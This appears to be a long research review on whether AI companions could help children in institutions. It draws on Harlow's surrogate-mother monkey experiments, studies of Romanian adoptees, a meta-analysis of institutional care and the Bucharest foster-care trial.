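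## Experiments on animals raised with artificial mothers

Researchers have raised infants with artificial mothers only in animal experiments, mostly on rhesus monkeys. The "better than nothing" argument assumes that an object can supply part of what a neglected infant lacks, and these experiments bear on that assumption. A newborn monkey is easier to study than a newborn child because within days it can crawl and cling well enough to show which of two objects it prefers.

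### Harlow's wire and cloth mothers

Most psychologists in the 1950s believed that infants love their mothers because their mothers feed them. Harry Harlow, of the University of Wisconsin, came to doubt this while raising infant monkeys on bottles. The monkeys clung to the gauze nappies on their cage floors and threw tantrums when staff took them away. *The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) described an experiment that separated feeding from touch.

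Eight newborn monkeys each lived alone in a cage with two artificial mothers, one of bare wire mesh and one covered in terry cloth. Four got milk from a bottle in the wire mother, and four from a bottle in the cloth mother. All eight spent far more time on the cloth mother, and those fed from the wire mother stayed on it no longer than feeding required. This is evidence against the idea that feeding creates an infant's bond with its mother.

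Harlow then tested whether the infants used the cloth mother as a safe haven. When a mechanical teddy bear marched towards them beating a drum, they fled to her and rubbed against her. Once calm, they turned to look at the bear, and some went up to it.

To test whether the cloth mother served as a secure base, Harlow put infant monkeys for three minutes at a time in an unfamiliar room with objects to explore, such as a wooden block and a doorknob. Without her, they often froze, screamed or rocked. With her there, they clung to her, then explored the objects, returning to her between one and the next. Observers scored signs of distress such as crying and crouching, and the scores were about half as high when she was present. *Love in Infant Monkeys*, a later report by Harlow, gives a larger effect, with scores nearly tripling in her absence. The wire mother did not calm the monkeys, even those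 that had never had another mother.

An infant monkey will treat an object that does nothing as a safe haven and a secure base. This makes it more plausible that a child could become attached to a machine, but it also means that such behaviour is weak evidence of how good a caregiver the machine is. The cloth mother's advantage over the wire one was that it was pleasant to cling to. In a talking plush bear, the plush provides that advantage rather than the chatbot, and a phone app gives a child even less to hold than the wire mother did.

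Infant monkeys that knew the cloth mother did not always need to touch her. When Harlow covered her with a clear plastic box, they were frustrated at first but soon used the box as a base for exploring. Their distress was only slightly higher than when they could reach her. These infants had already spent months clinging to her, so the result may not extend to companions that a child has only seen on a screen.

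Four other monkeys had no artificial mother until they were about eight months old. At first they screamed and avoided both the wire and cloth mothers, but they began to approach after a day or two and were soon spending 8 to 10 hours a day on the cloth one. Harlow says this was little more than half the time spent by infants who had had a cloth mother from birth. The late starters also took less reassurance from it and soon lost interest after a separation, whereas the infants raised with it from birth still responded to it after 18 months apart. Four monkeys are weak evidence for a sensitive period, but the results suggest that a bond can form late and be shallower.

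Harlow concluded that an infant's bond with a cloth mother was essentially the same as with a real one, although he had observed only two infants with their own mothers. He admired the cloth mother for its infinite patience, for being available 24 hours a day and for never scolding. Manufacturers now advertise companion robots in much the same way.

### Clinging without normal development

The infants' later development contradicted this conclusion. In the early 1960s, Harlow's laboratory reported that many monkeys raised with cloth mothers could not play, mate or care for their young normally once they grew up, though they had shown few signs of these problems as infants.

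These monkeys had also grown up without playmates, so it is hard to say how much of the failure came from having an artificial mother. Arling and Harlow (1967), in *Effects of social deprivation on maternal behavior of rhesus monkeys*, found that females who had lacked both their mothers and early contact with peers were clearly inadequate mothers. The most notorious cases were monkeys that had grown up in social isolation. Harlow and Suomi (1971), in *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys*, report that most of these females ignored or abused their first infants, and that several killed them. Their brutality was an effect of isolation, so it is not evidence against cloth mothers.

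The abused infant monkeys kept trying to cling to their mothers, week after week. Harlow's group saw the same persistence with cloth mothers built to blast the infant with compressed air, shake it violently or push out brass spikes. The infants held on tighter, or waited for the spikes to retract and climbed back on. Likewise, a child who will not let go of a toy may be showing how much she needs something to hold, regardless of how the toy affects her.

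A small experiment by Harlow and Suomi shows more directly what a cloth mother could repair. Four monkeys spent their first six months in total isolation and then two weeks alone in ordinary cages. The researchers then gave each one a heated cloth mother. Within days the monkeys were touching it more and more, and their disturbed behaviour declined. Two weeks later the researchers housed them in pairs, and the monkeys began to play and explore almost at once. But their play was clumsy, and six months later it had hardly improved.

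Harlow and Suomi proposed that the cloth mother taught the monkeys to accept contact and gave them some security, but could provide no further social stimulation. After that, the monkeys had only each other to learn from. This is plausible, but the experiment had no matching group of isolates without cloth mothers, so some of the early improvement may have come from leaving isolation.

### Moving mothers and dogs

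William Mason, who had worked with Harlow, asked how much of the trouble arose because a cloth mother never moves. In 1975 he and Gershon Berkson compared infant monkeys whose artificial mothers stood still with others whose artificial mothers moved around the cage. Only the infants with stationary mothers developed habitual body-rocking, which is also common among children in institutions.

The moving mothers prevented one visible symptom of deprivation, but their benefit was limited. Brunelli, Blake and Willits (2014) summarize this work in *Effects of a mechanical response-contingent surrogate on the development of behaviors*. They report that infants sucking their own fingers and toes was equally common in both groups, and that movement may not have made the infants explore more. Social difficulties could also persist. In *Effects of maternal mobility, partner, and endocrine state on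 social responsiveness*, Anderson, McKenney and Mason (1977) studied monkeys aged four to five that had spent their first year with moving or stationary cloth mothers. Males from the moving-mother group generally held back from social interaction at first.

Mason also raised monkeys with dogs. Besides moving, a dog responds to what the monkey does and acts on its own, so the monkey has to adjust to it. In *Formation and expression of filial attachment in rhesus monkeys*, Mason and Capitanio (1988) followed monkeys raised with either dogs or inanimate mothers. At two months, some were strongly attached to their substitute mothers and others weakly, but by four months all were attached and this difference had disappeared. They still showed signs of attachment when testing ended at 44 months. An unfamiliar substitute of the same type also comforted them, though less than their own did.

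Monkeys raised with an object became attached to it much as others did to a dog. The main difference was how responsive they were to their surroundings. Wood, Mason and Kenney (1979), in *Contrasts in visual responsiveness and emotional arousal between rhesus monkeys*, showed coloured slides to young monkeys raised each way. Those raised with dogs looked more often and for longer, and reacted much more to whether a picture was new or complex. Both groups had lived in outdoor cages with plenty to look at, so a lack of things to look at cannot explain the difference.

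However, *Cognitive style* (Capitanio and Mason, 2000), which reported four experiments over five years, found no difference between monkeys raised with dogs and those raised with objects on most measures of problem-solving performance. These studies compared dogs with objects, so they cannot show that monkeys raised with dogs developed normally. They also do not show which of a dog's many advantages mattered. But they are a reason not to use the strength of a child's attachment to a companion as a measure of how the companion affects her development.

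### An artificial mother that responded

Brunelli and colleagues came closest to testing responsiveness, the feature that separates an AI toy from an ordinary one. They gave infant monkeys in a research nursery woolly cylinders with milk bottles on top. For six infants, pressing a felt circle on the cylinder set off a vibrating heartbeat, and squeezing a dummy played a recorded call of a monkey mother. Another six had cylinders that looked the same but moved less and did not respond. From about five weeks of age, every infant also lived with a partner.

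The responsive artificial mother made no significant difference to any behaviour the team measured. This counts against the idea that contingent responses help in themselves, but the test was weak. Wires came loose and batteries failed, so the infants often got no response. The infants also lived in pairs that received the same treatment, which left only three cages to compare with three others. Even when the device worked, it gave the same heartbeat whether the infant was hungry, frightened or bored, so its responses were contingent but not sensitive to the infant's needs. Brunelli and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which infants who could control events around them became more confident and explored more.

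The team then compared all twelve infants, as one group, with ten from an earlier study, who had lived under the same conditions but with a small stuffed animal instead of a cylinder. Infants with cylinders clung to their partners in 5.6% of observation intervals, compared with 11.1% for infants with stuffed animals. Those with cylinders also explored objects other than the cylinder more often, in 29.0% of intervals compared with 21.9%. Monkeys raised only with peers often hold on to each other so much that neither can explore, so less clinging is probably an improvement.

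But they were also less friendly to their partners, showing affiliative behaviour in 10.6% of intervals, compared with 18.5%. Brunelli and colleagues suggest that the infants may have directed this behaviour at the cylinder, at monkeys in nearby cages or at staff instead, which would be a good sign if it meant they were comfortable with more companions. The cylinder may also have displaced the partner to a small extent. The infants tended to become friendlier to their partners again as staff took the cylinders away, though the change was just short of statistical significance.

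### Rat pups stroked with a brush

A mother rat licks her pups many times a day, and experimenters can imitate this with a brush. In work published from 2001 onwards, Alison Fleming's group at the University of Toronto took pups from their mothers a few days after birth and raised each one alone in a plastic cup, with milk fed through a tube into its stomach. All the pups needed a little stroking to make them urinate and defecate. Some received several extra stroking sessions a day.

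As adults, the isolated rats did worse on tests of attention, and the females licked and crouched over their pups less than normal mothers do. Extra stroking reversed the attention deficits and improved the females' maternal behaviour, though not to the level of rats raised by their mothers. In a later experiment, stroking combined with the smell of the nest and a companion of the same age repaired some of the deficits in maternal behaviour and in learning from other rats. Since the pups got all three together, we can't tell how much the companion contributed.

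The experimenters stroked the pups on their own schedule, regardless of what the pups did, so some benefits of care don't require responsiveness. This makes purely physical help, such as holding or massage, look more promising for infants than conversation. It also makes it less surprising that Harlow's cloth mother comforted infant monkeys so well.

### Recovery with younger monkeys

For years, attempts to rehabilitate isolated monkeys mostly failed. When Harlow's laboratory placed monkeys isolated for six months with normal monkeys of the same age, the normal ones often attacked them. The six-month isolates eventually began to play a little with each other, but those isolated for a full year did not.

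Harlow and Suomi therefore looked for partners that would be friendly, persistent and not much more advanced than the isolates. They chose three-month-old females as "therapists" for four males that had spent their first six months alone. At first each isolate met one therapist for two hours a day, three days a week. Later the monkeys met in groups of four in a playroom.

The isolates responded by huddling in a corner. The therapists went over and clung to them, and within a week the isolates were clinging back. Meanwhile the therapists were learning to play among themselves and kept trying to draw the isolates in. By one year of age, the isolates explored, moved about and played roughly as much as the therapists. *Monkey Psychiatrists* also reports that the isolates' disturbed behaviour had nearly disappeared within six months of this treatment.

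The therapists were female, so they chased each other but rarely wrestled the way young males do. The isolates ended up playing mostly like males, so they cannot have learned everything by imitation. Harlow and Suomi concluded that an isolate needs a companion that makes contact acceptable and then offers increasingly sophisticated interaction. The cloth mother could do only the first. A current AI toy might do some of the second, but the therapists were also learning and changing. They also approached isolates that did not approach them, so a toy that waits for the child to speak would be little use to a withdrawn child.

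The results are remarkable, but they come from only four animals, none of which had reached adulthood. Late treatment can also leave serious problems in place. Researchers housed one 12-year-old female isolate with an infant monkey for 20 weeks. She became 24 times as likely to behave socially but kept slapping and biting herself as before. Foster care is a much more direct test of whether living partners can reverse early deprivation in children.

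### A substitute alongside company or instead of it

The therapist monkeys had also grown up without mothers. After a month in the nursery, each lived with a simple cloth mother and spent two hours a day with other infants. Harlow and Suomi describe their social development as relatively normal, which is far better than the outcome for monkeys with a cloth mother and no playmates. A substitute mother may therefore do less harm, and perhaps some good, when the infant also spends regular time with living companions.

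The amount of time infants spend with peers seems to matter. Bastian (2003) compared monkeys raised by their mothers, monkeys raised with peers, and monkeys raised with an artificial mother and limited access to peers. At age three, the monkeys with artificial mothers ranked below both other groups. Low rank isn't a disorder, since every hierarchy has a bottom, but the result does suggest that the artificial mother failed to make up for having less company. In the experiment with the woolly cylinders, by contrast, the infants kept their partners full-time and seemed to benefit in some ways.

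The largest study gives less reason to expect complete recovery. *Primate Evidence on the Late Health Effects of Early Life Adversity* (Conti, Hansman and colleagues, 2012) analysed the health records of 231 monkeys that researchers had randomly assigned at birth to these same three upbringings. It found that growing up without a mother caused long-term harm to health, and that a normal social environment later in life did not compensate for it. A monkey can therefore play normally at one year old and still have lasting damage. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of a few cages.

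### Applying the results to children

A rhesus monkey is more mature at birth than a human baby and grows up four or five times as fast. It can climb onto an artificial mother and hold on, whereas a newborn child depends on someone to pick her up. Results vary even among macaques. AAVS's *Maternal Deprivation Report*, a critique from opponents of animal experiments, argues that many of the detailed findings do not carry over from rhesus to pigtail monkeys, let alone to humans. Its sponsors have an interest in that conclusion, but the report mainly disputes details and accepts that early deprivation does gross harm.

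The experimental conditions were also more extreme than those in most children's homes. The girl on the ward has fourteen other toddlers around her and sees several staff a day, so the infant monkeys raised with both peers and an artificial mother are a closer comparison than those caged alone with a piece of cloth. Results from total isolation probably overstate how badly she would develop with a bear. They may also overstate how much the bear could comfort her, since an isolated infant has no other source of comfort.

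None of the artificial mothers could talk. This matters little for a six-month-old baby, but a five-year-old can learn words from a machine, tell it about her fears and follow its advice to fetch an adult. The animal experiments can't show how much any of this would help her. They are most informative about infants and toddlers, and suggest that a machine might comfort them without providing most of what they need to develop socially.

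Researchers could not ethically settle the question by repeating Harlow's experiment on children, because they would have to deliberately keep infants away from people, expecting permanent harm and no benefit to the infants. No guardian could properly consent to that. Studies of children therefore have to start with children who are already deprived, and any trial has to add to their care without reducing their contact with people.

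## Studies of children who left institutions at different ages

After the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fell in December 1989, foreign families adopted many children from the country's orphanages. Most of the children had entered within weeks of birth, so the length of their stay depended largely on how old they were when foreign families could adopt. Researchers call this a natural experiment because an outside event sorted the children into short and long stays. The comparison is nearly as useful as a deliberate experiment, though the sorting was less reliable than random assignment.

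The comparison tests the first premise of the "better than nothing" argument, that children with very little human contact suffer serious and lasting harm. It also provides evidence about how soon help has to arrive.

### The English and Romanian Adoptees study

This study follows 165 children who came from Romania to British families in the early 1990s, when they were between two weeks and 43 months old. It compares them with 52 children who were adopted within the UK before the age of six months and had not been deprived. Because both groups were adopted, adoption itself is less likely to explain any difference between them.

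The orphanages had kept the children in cots without toys, fed them too little and given them almost no individual care. Most had severe developmental delays when they arrived in Britain. Their new families were generally well off, stable and supportive, and only one adoption broke down.

Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017), in *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, divided the Romanian children into 67 who had spent less than six months in an institution and 98 who had spent more. The children with shorter stays had about as few problems as the UK adoptees at almost every age, up to the last assessment, at 22 to 25. From age six into adulthood, those with longer stays had higher rates of autistic symptoms, disinhibited social engagement, and inattention and overactivity.

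The risk of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) seems to rise sharply between 6 and 12 months of deprivation and then level off. In *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant*, Kennedy, Kreppner and colleagues (2016) found ADHD in 29.3% of the young adults who had experienced more than six months of deprivation, compared with 3.8% of the others. Among those with more than six months, the rate was 34.4% after 6 to 24 months and 23.1% after more than 24 months, a difference that chance could easily produce.

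The evidence that a short stay is harmless is weaker than it looks, because only 46 of the 67 children in the short-stay group had lived in an institution. The other 21 had come straight from a family home. However, Kennedy and colleagues found no difference in ADHD between the two sets of children.

### Quasi-autism and adult life

Autism normally has a strong genetic component, and researchers have ruled out ordinary differences in parenting as a primary cause, so they were surprised to find so much of it among the Romanian adoptees. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi-autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) reports that 20 children met the full diagnostic criteria and eight more passed the threshold on a screening questionnaire. All 28 had spent more than six months in deprivation. They approached other people unusually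 readily, and the condition was less concentrated in boys than autism usually is. Michael Rutter, who started the study, called it quasi-autism, partly because it seemed to be fading by the age of six.

It persisted into adulthood. The team followed 26 of these children, leaving out two with specific biological risks such as foetal alcohol syndrome. Of those with employment data, 59% were unemployed as adults, compared with 26% of the other long-stay adoptees and 11% of those with little or no deprivation. Yet they were about as satisfied with life as the other groups.

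The long-stay group also did worse as adults. About 36% were unemployed, compared with 14% of the UK adoptees, and 43% had made significant use of mental health services between the ages of 15 and 23, compared with about 10%. But 15 of them, roughly a fifth, had none of the problems Sonuga-Barke and colleagues measured, at any age.

Intelligence recovered better than social behaviour, though probably not completely. An IQ below 80 was far more common in the long-stay group at six, but by adulthood it was no more common than among the UK adoptees. However, in *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*, Mackes, Golm and colleagues (2020) scanned 67 of the Romanian adoptees and 21 of the UK adoptees as young adults and found that the Romanian group's IQ was still about 11 points lower on average.

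The scans also showed that the Romanian adoptees' brains were 8.57% smaller. Each extra month of deprivation was associated with a further reduction of 0.27%, so by this estimate a child who left at 30 months would have a brain about 6.5% smaller than one who left at six months. Differences in height, birth weight, weight at adoption and genes linked to brain size did not explain the result. Brain size falls gradually as deprivation lengthens, whereas behavioural problems rise abruptly beyond a certain point. Both could be true if a child's brain can compensate for a small loss but not for a larger one, though nobody has shown this.

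### Late depression, later stress and later help

The difference in depression and anxiety emerged later. At age six, the long-stay adoptees had no more emotional problems than the others, but by their early twenties their rate of such problems was three to four times as high. *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* attributes much of this increase to earlier developmental problems, which left the adoptees more likely to be unemployed and to have poor friendships as they entered adulthood.

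Another possibility is that early deprivation makes people more sensitive to later stress. Rizeq, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events*, tested this with 170 adoptees who had reported stressful events at 15. Neither events outside their control, such as a bereavement, nor events they had some control over did more damage to the long-stay group than to the others. Trouble with peers predicted more emotional problems, but only in the long-stay group. This was the one positive result among six tests, and if the tests were independent, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one such result by luck (1 − 0.95⁶), so the finding needs repeating in other adoptees.

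The most hopeful findings come from Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*. Romanian adoptees who had received psychological therapy or special help at school by age 11 later improved more in autistic symptoms, disinhibited social engagement, ADHD and IQ than those who had not, but they did not have better mental health as adults.

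It is hard to know how much of the improvement the help caused. Families and schools seek help for the children with the worst problems, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme on the next measurement even without help. Consistent with this, autistic symptoms in this study fell in the half of the children who began with more of them and rose in the half who began with fewer. Children who had more bad experiences with family and peers also improved more in autistic symptoms and ADHD, though not after the team adjusted for other factors, and those experiences probably did not cause the improvement. Still, the link between professional help and improvement also appeared within the high-symptom half, so the help may have had a real benefit. Teachers and therapists provided that help, so the result is not evidence that a machine could.

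### Friendliness to strangers after adoption

To measure disinhibited social engagement, researchers asked parents whether their child was too friendly with strangers, asked intrusive questions or seemed unaware of social boundaries. The log odds reported by Sonuga-Barke and colleagues convert to odds about 15 times as high in the long-stay group as among the UK adoptees at age six, and about 12 times as high in young adulthood. The adult figure is imprecise, and anything from about 3 to 60 times would fit the data. Even so, the problem clearly continued into adulthood, although researchers had previously thought it was confined to childhood.

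Poor relationships with the adoptive parents do not seem to explain this. As young adults, 68% of the long-stay group described a good relationship with their parents, compared with 50% of the UK adoptees, though the difference could be due to chance. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues report that 60% of the Romanian adoptees were already securely attached to their new parents at age four.

The other children often formed unusual attachments. *Child-parent attachment following early institutional deprivation* (2003), which covered 111 of the Romanian children, found that deprivation made secure attachment less likely and atypical patterns more likely, and that longer deprivation had a stronger effect. Deprivation did not raise the rate of ordinary insecure attachment. *Adoptees’ responses to separation from, and reunion with, their adoptive parent* (2019) found that children with these atypical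 patterns at age four also had more persistent autistic symptoms.

Other groups of adoptees show similar problems. *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania* (Zeanah, 2005) describes a study by Chisholm in which indiscriminate friendliness did not decline between 11 and 39 months after adoption, at least in children who had left institutions after eight months of age. Insecurely attached children were friendlier to strangers on only one of two measures. *The impact of psychosocial adversity on brain and behaviour* reviews brain scans in which responses to the mother and to a stranger differed less in children adopted at older ages.

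A child can therefore be securely attached to a parent and still lack the usual caution with strangers. If years with devoted parents often fail to restore that caution, an AI companion seems unlikely to restore it. Even if a child could form a secure attachment to the companion, that would not show that the child had learned whom to trust.

### Harm across 308 studies

The Romanian orphanages were exceptionally bad, so these results may not apply to an ordinary children's home. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues combined 308 studies from more than 60 countries, covering over 100,000 children, almost half of whom had lived in institutions. The table gives the average difference between institution-raised and family-raised children as Hedges' g. The third column converts this into the share of institution-raised children who would score below the family-raised average if scores in both groups followed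 bell curves of equal width. The last column gives the improvement between the first and last assessments after children left the institutions.

| Outcome | Harm (g) | Share below the family-raised average | Later catch-up (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head circumference | 1.44 | 93% | 0.97 |
| Physical growth | 1.18 | 88% | 1.05 |
| Cognition | 0.81 | 79% | 0.57 |
| Attention | 0.50 | 69% | too few studies |
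| Socioemotional development | 0.32 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Physical health | 0.29 | 61% | too few studies |

These are averages over very different institutions, and for most outcomes sampling error could not explain about 90% of the variation between studies. The harm to cognition was largest in children aged up to 42 months, at 1.15, and roughly half that in older children. Attention problems tended to be larger at later ages, perhaps because they are hard to detect in toddlers.

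Some of the harm may also have occurred before the children entered the institution. Four-fifths of the studies compared children in institutions with population norms or with children living with their birth parents. Children who enter institutions are more likely to have been born prematurely, exposed to alcohol in the womb or neglected at home, and few studies had the data to adjust for these differences.

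The small socioemotional figure is probably too low. Most studies used standard questionnaires that parents or carers filled in. These ask about common problems such as worry and fighting, and mostly leave out the unusual ones that follow deprivation, including disinhibited social engagement and quasi-autism. Some researchers assessed the children months or years after they left the institution, when family life might already have helped. Children in harsh institutions may also learn not to show emotion, so a carer with many children to watch could mistake a silent child for a contented one.

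Attachment measures show much worse results. In 11 studies with 471 children, only 24% of those in institutions were securely attached to their closest caregiver there, compared with a norm of 62%. Another 57% had attachments that were disorganised or that researchers could not classify, compared with 15%. The effect sizes (g) are 0.76 and 1.18, in the same range as those for cognition and growth. Some of the unclassifiable children may not have formed an attachment to the staff member the researchers had picked.

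The same questionnaires make the catch-up figure of 0.07 hard to interpret. If they miss the problem, they will miss the recovery as well.

### Whether timing or length of stay matters

If every child enters an institution at birth, age on leaving equals length of stay, and no statistical method can separate their effects. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine sensitive periods in any detail for this reason, though people often infer from the Romanian results that the first months or years are a sensitive period.

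If deprivation does its damage between 6 and 24 months of age, a child who enters an institution at birth should be fine if she leaves at four months, but not if she leaves at 18 months. The same would be true if any 18 months of deprivation were harmful, at any age. Telling the two explanations apart requires studying children who entered late. A child who lives with her family until she is two and then spends 18 months in an institution should escape most of the harm if timing matters, but not if only length of stay does.

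Van IJzendoorn and colleagues cite Greek studies suggesting that children who enter institutions after infancy avoid the most serious effects. They also note that the Romanian adoptees who left at 12 to 24 months were affected as severely as those who stayed longer, while children who left before six months had good outcomes. They therefore regard 6 to 24 months as an especially sensitive period.

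This is plausible, but neither piece of evidence is strong. Children who enter late have had some family life first, and may differ in other ways from children whose parents gave them up at birth. The levelling-off after 12 months might mean the sensitive period was ending, or that the children were already about as badly affected as these measures can detect. Deaths could also have contributed. By some estimates 40% of the children in the Romanian institutions died each winter, so those who stayed longest may have been unusually resilient.

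Across 89 studies, longer stays in institutions were associated with worse development. The association was strongest for physical growth (g = 0.95), followed by cognition (g = 0.39) and socioemotional development (g = 0.18). These results do not prove that longer stays cause more harm, because adoptive parents may choose healthier children first. This is less of a concern with the Romanian adoptees, whose departure date depended heavily on when the regime fell.

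### Comparing the proposed cut-offs

*How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* (Nelson, Zeanah and Fox, 2019) lists ages by which a child needs to have joined a family to benefit most. These ages come from a randomised trial of foster care in Bucharest. The trial randomised which children received a foster family, but not the age at which they joined it. Only 68 children received one, and none was younger than about six months, so the trial cannot test a cut-off as early as the one in the English study.

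| Outcome | Proposed cut-off | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic symptoms, disinhibited social engagement, inattention | 6 months | Fairly firm for extreme deprivation, since it held from age six into adulthood, but always in the same children |
| Repetitive movements, physical growth | 12 months | Tentative, from one trial with few children at each age |
| Spoken language and understanding | 15 months | Tentative, for the same reason |
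| Secure attachment | 24 months | Tentative, though other studies also find that earlier is better |
| IQ | 24 months | Weak as a lasting limit, since the difference at age four and a half had gone by eight |

Other studies suggest different cut-off ages. Nelson and colleagues mention one in which children adopted from Romania after four months had lower IQs than those adopted earlier, but comparing two groups does not establish four months as a cut-off. *The impact of early life experiences on inhibitory control and working memory* reports that risk may jump at about 6 months in Romanian institutions but at 18 months in Russian ones, depending on how severe conditions are. If so, no single cut-off age applies to all children.

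For children in a better institution, some outcomes may have no age cut-off. *Mentalizing and Attachment From Infancy to Young Adulthood* followed people who had left the Metera Babies Centre in Athens. At 24, those adopted by 18 months averaged 2.93 on a measure of the ability to understand behaviour in terms of thoughts and feelings. Those adopted later averaged 2.79, and a comparison group averaged 2.73. But the study had only 14 early adoptees, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

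Help can still be useful after any of these ages. Nelson and colleagues describe Barbara Tizard's research on British residential nurseries, in which children adopted before age four and a half had caught up in IQ with family-raised children by age eight.

### Which missing ingredient did the harm

Adoption changed almost everything in these children's lives at once. They got more food, medical care, toys, touch and conversation, and above all they got parents who stayed. Van IJzendoorn, Palacios and colleagues (2011), in *Children in Institutional Care*, use the term "structural neglect" for the combination of poor physical resources, unstable staffing and inadequate interaction with caregivers. Because these usually occur together, comparing early and late leavers cannot show which one did the harm. An AI companion supplies at most a few of the things adoption provided, so these comparisons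 cannot show how much it would help.

Ho and King (2021), in *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression*, separate deprivation into material, cognitive and emotional kinds and suggest that these affect the brain differently. Material deprivation, such as poor nutrition, is strongly linked to slower brain growth. A lack of comfort from caregivers may instead make some circuits that regulate emotion mature too early. The evidence for this is mixed, but if it is right, a talking toy might make up for some missing stimulation but do nothing about material or emotional deprivation.

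Malnutrition clearly accounts for part of the harm. Among Romanian adoptees who left institutions before six months of age, those who had been badly underweight had heads nearly three standard deviations smaller than average at age six, while those who had not been underweight showed no significant reduction. Malnutrition worsened outcomes independently of psychosocial deprivation, which implies that each did some damage of its own.

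The British nurseries had fewer children per carer than most institutions, and the children's IQs were in the low-to-average range while they lived there. Yet Nelson and colleagues report that most of the children continued to have seriously disturbed attachments, even when their IQs had become normal. Some also remained overly friendly to strangers. Adequate stimulation may therefore protect intelligence without giving a child what she needs to form normal attachments, which may include a constant caregiver.

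Studies inside institutions also find less indiscriminate friendliness among children who have a preferred caregiver or are a favourite of the staff. In Portugal, lacking a preferred caregiver predicted such friendliness even after researchers controlled for prenatal and family risks. It is unclear whether the relationship protects these children or whether easy-tempered, attractive children are more likely both to become favourites and to develop well. No study has tested whether an AI companion could serve as the preferred figure, and one that treats every child as its favourite may not have the same effect.

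### Infants, older children and AI companions

Every cut-off in the table is at or before age two, when children mostly can't hold a conversation yet. So the children with the most to lose from another few months in an institution are also the least able to use an AI companion for conversation, which is what it does best. It could still respond to their babbling or play a soothing sound, but its manufacturer is likely to claim much more than that.

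For these infants, the dispute over whether timing or length of stay matters more makes little practical difference. A ten-month-old who waits another year for a family is deprived for longer, and at what may be the worst age. If buying AI companions leads the director of a children's home to search less urgently for foster parents, the infants will probably lose more than they gain.

The dispute does matter for older children. If harm depends mainly on length of stay, each further year harms a five-year-old too. If it depends mainly on timing, a five-year-old who entered last year may have avoided the most serious harm, while one who entered at birth may already have suffered much of it. The child who entered last year could probably make better use of a companion than any infant, since she can talk and has already known a family, but these studies also give less reason to expect severe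 harm in her than in the other children.

A trial of AI companions would need to measure more than vocabulary and mood, and standard questionnaires could fail to detect a child's tendency to walk off with strangers. The trial would also need to follow children past age 15, because most of the depression in the Romanian adoptees appeared after that age.

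## Trials of foster care and of better institutional care

Children who leave an institution early may differ from those who stay, because adoptive parents and officials help decide who goes. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who leaves. Only one team, in Bucharest, has done this with foster care. Others have tried to improve care inside institutions or coach foster parents. This work is most directly relevant to the last premise of the "better than nothing" argument, that nobody can provide more human care instead. It also gives some idea of what a substitute for a parent has to provide.

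### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

In 2001, a team led by the American researchers Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah screened 187 young children in Bucharest's six institutions for that age group. They excluded 51 with serious medical conditions, such as genetic syndromes or signs of foetal alcohol syndrome. The other 136 were between 6 and 31 months old, and their parents had abandoned them at or soon after birth. Each carer looked after about twelve children.

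The team wrote the children's identifiers on slips of paper and drew them from a hat, keeping siblings together. Half went to foster families, and the rest received "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution. The team also recruited 72 children of similar ages who had never lived in an institution.

Foster care barely existed in the city, so the team advertised for families, screened them and chose 56 to look after the 68 children. The foster parents received a salary and regular visits from social workers, who could consult American clinicians. The social workers helped them understand a child's behaviour in light of her time in the institution, and encouraged them to commit to the child as a parent would. The children moved in at an average age of nearly two. The trial ended when they reached 54 months, and the Romanian authorities took over supporting the families.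 The researchers have kept testing the children into their twenties.

By age 18, all but 13 of the care-as-usual children had joined a family of some kind, and 37 of the 65 foster children the team could follow had left their original foster family. The researchers still compare the children by the group they were randomly assigned to, because regrouping them by where they ended up would lose the benefit of random assignment. The trial therefore compares early, well-supported foster care with a later and more haphazard route out of the institution, so it probably understates the difference between growing up in a family and growing up in an institution.

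### What foster care changed

*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (King, Guyon-Harris and colleagues, 2023) combined 7,088 scores from assessments between 30 months and 18 years. The foster children did better by 0.26 standard deviations on IQ, physical growth and brain activity taken together, and their psychiatric symptoms were lower by 0.25 standard deviations. Both differences were about as large in adolescence as in early childhood, whereas the benefits of early programmes tend to fade.

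The table breaks these averages down. A positive number favours foster care, and where the range includes zero, chance could explain the difference.

| Outcome | Benefit of foster care (standard deviations) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive attachment disorder symptoms | 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.81 |
| IQ | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Disinhibited social engagement | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.56 |
| Physical growth | 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.48 |
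| Anxiety and depression | 0.22 | 0.03 to 0.42 |
| Aggression and rule-breaking | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Brain activity (alpha waves) | 0.06 | −0.16 to 0.29 |
| ADHD symptoms | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.24 |

The IQ and growth results are the most trustworthy because testers measured the children directly. The attachment disorder scores come from interviews with caregivers, who knew where the child lived, and foster parents may describe the children in their care more favorably than institution staff do. The average effect of foster care on aggression combines almost no difference in early childhood with a clear one in adolescence.

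The English study of Romanian adoptees found lasting inattention and indiscriminate friendliness after more than six months of deprivation. Every foster child in Bucharest was older than six months at placement, so that finding fits the lack of any benefit for ADHD, but it fits less well with the benefit for disinhibited social engagement. The risk of disinhibited social engagement may rise at six months, but a good family can evidently still reduce the problem in a child placed at two.

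The advantage in IQ lasted into adulthood. *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports average IQs at 18 of about 73 for the foster group, 65 for the care-as-usual group and 95 for those who had never lived in an institution. Carefully chosen foster families with professional support thus closed about nine points of a thirty-point gap. Some of the rest may have causes that no later care could undo, such as poor nutrition before birth. Even so, anyone who expects a toy to do nearly as much as these families did needs very good evidence.

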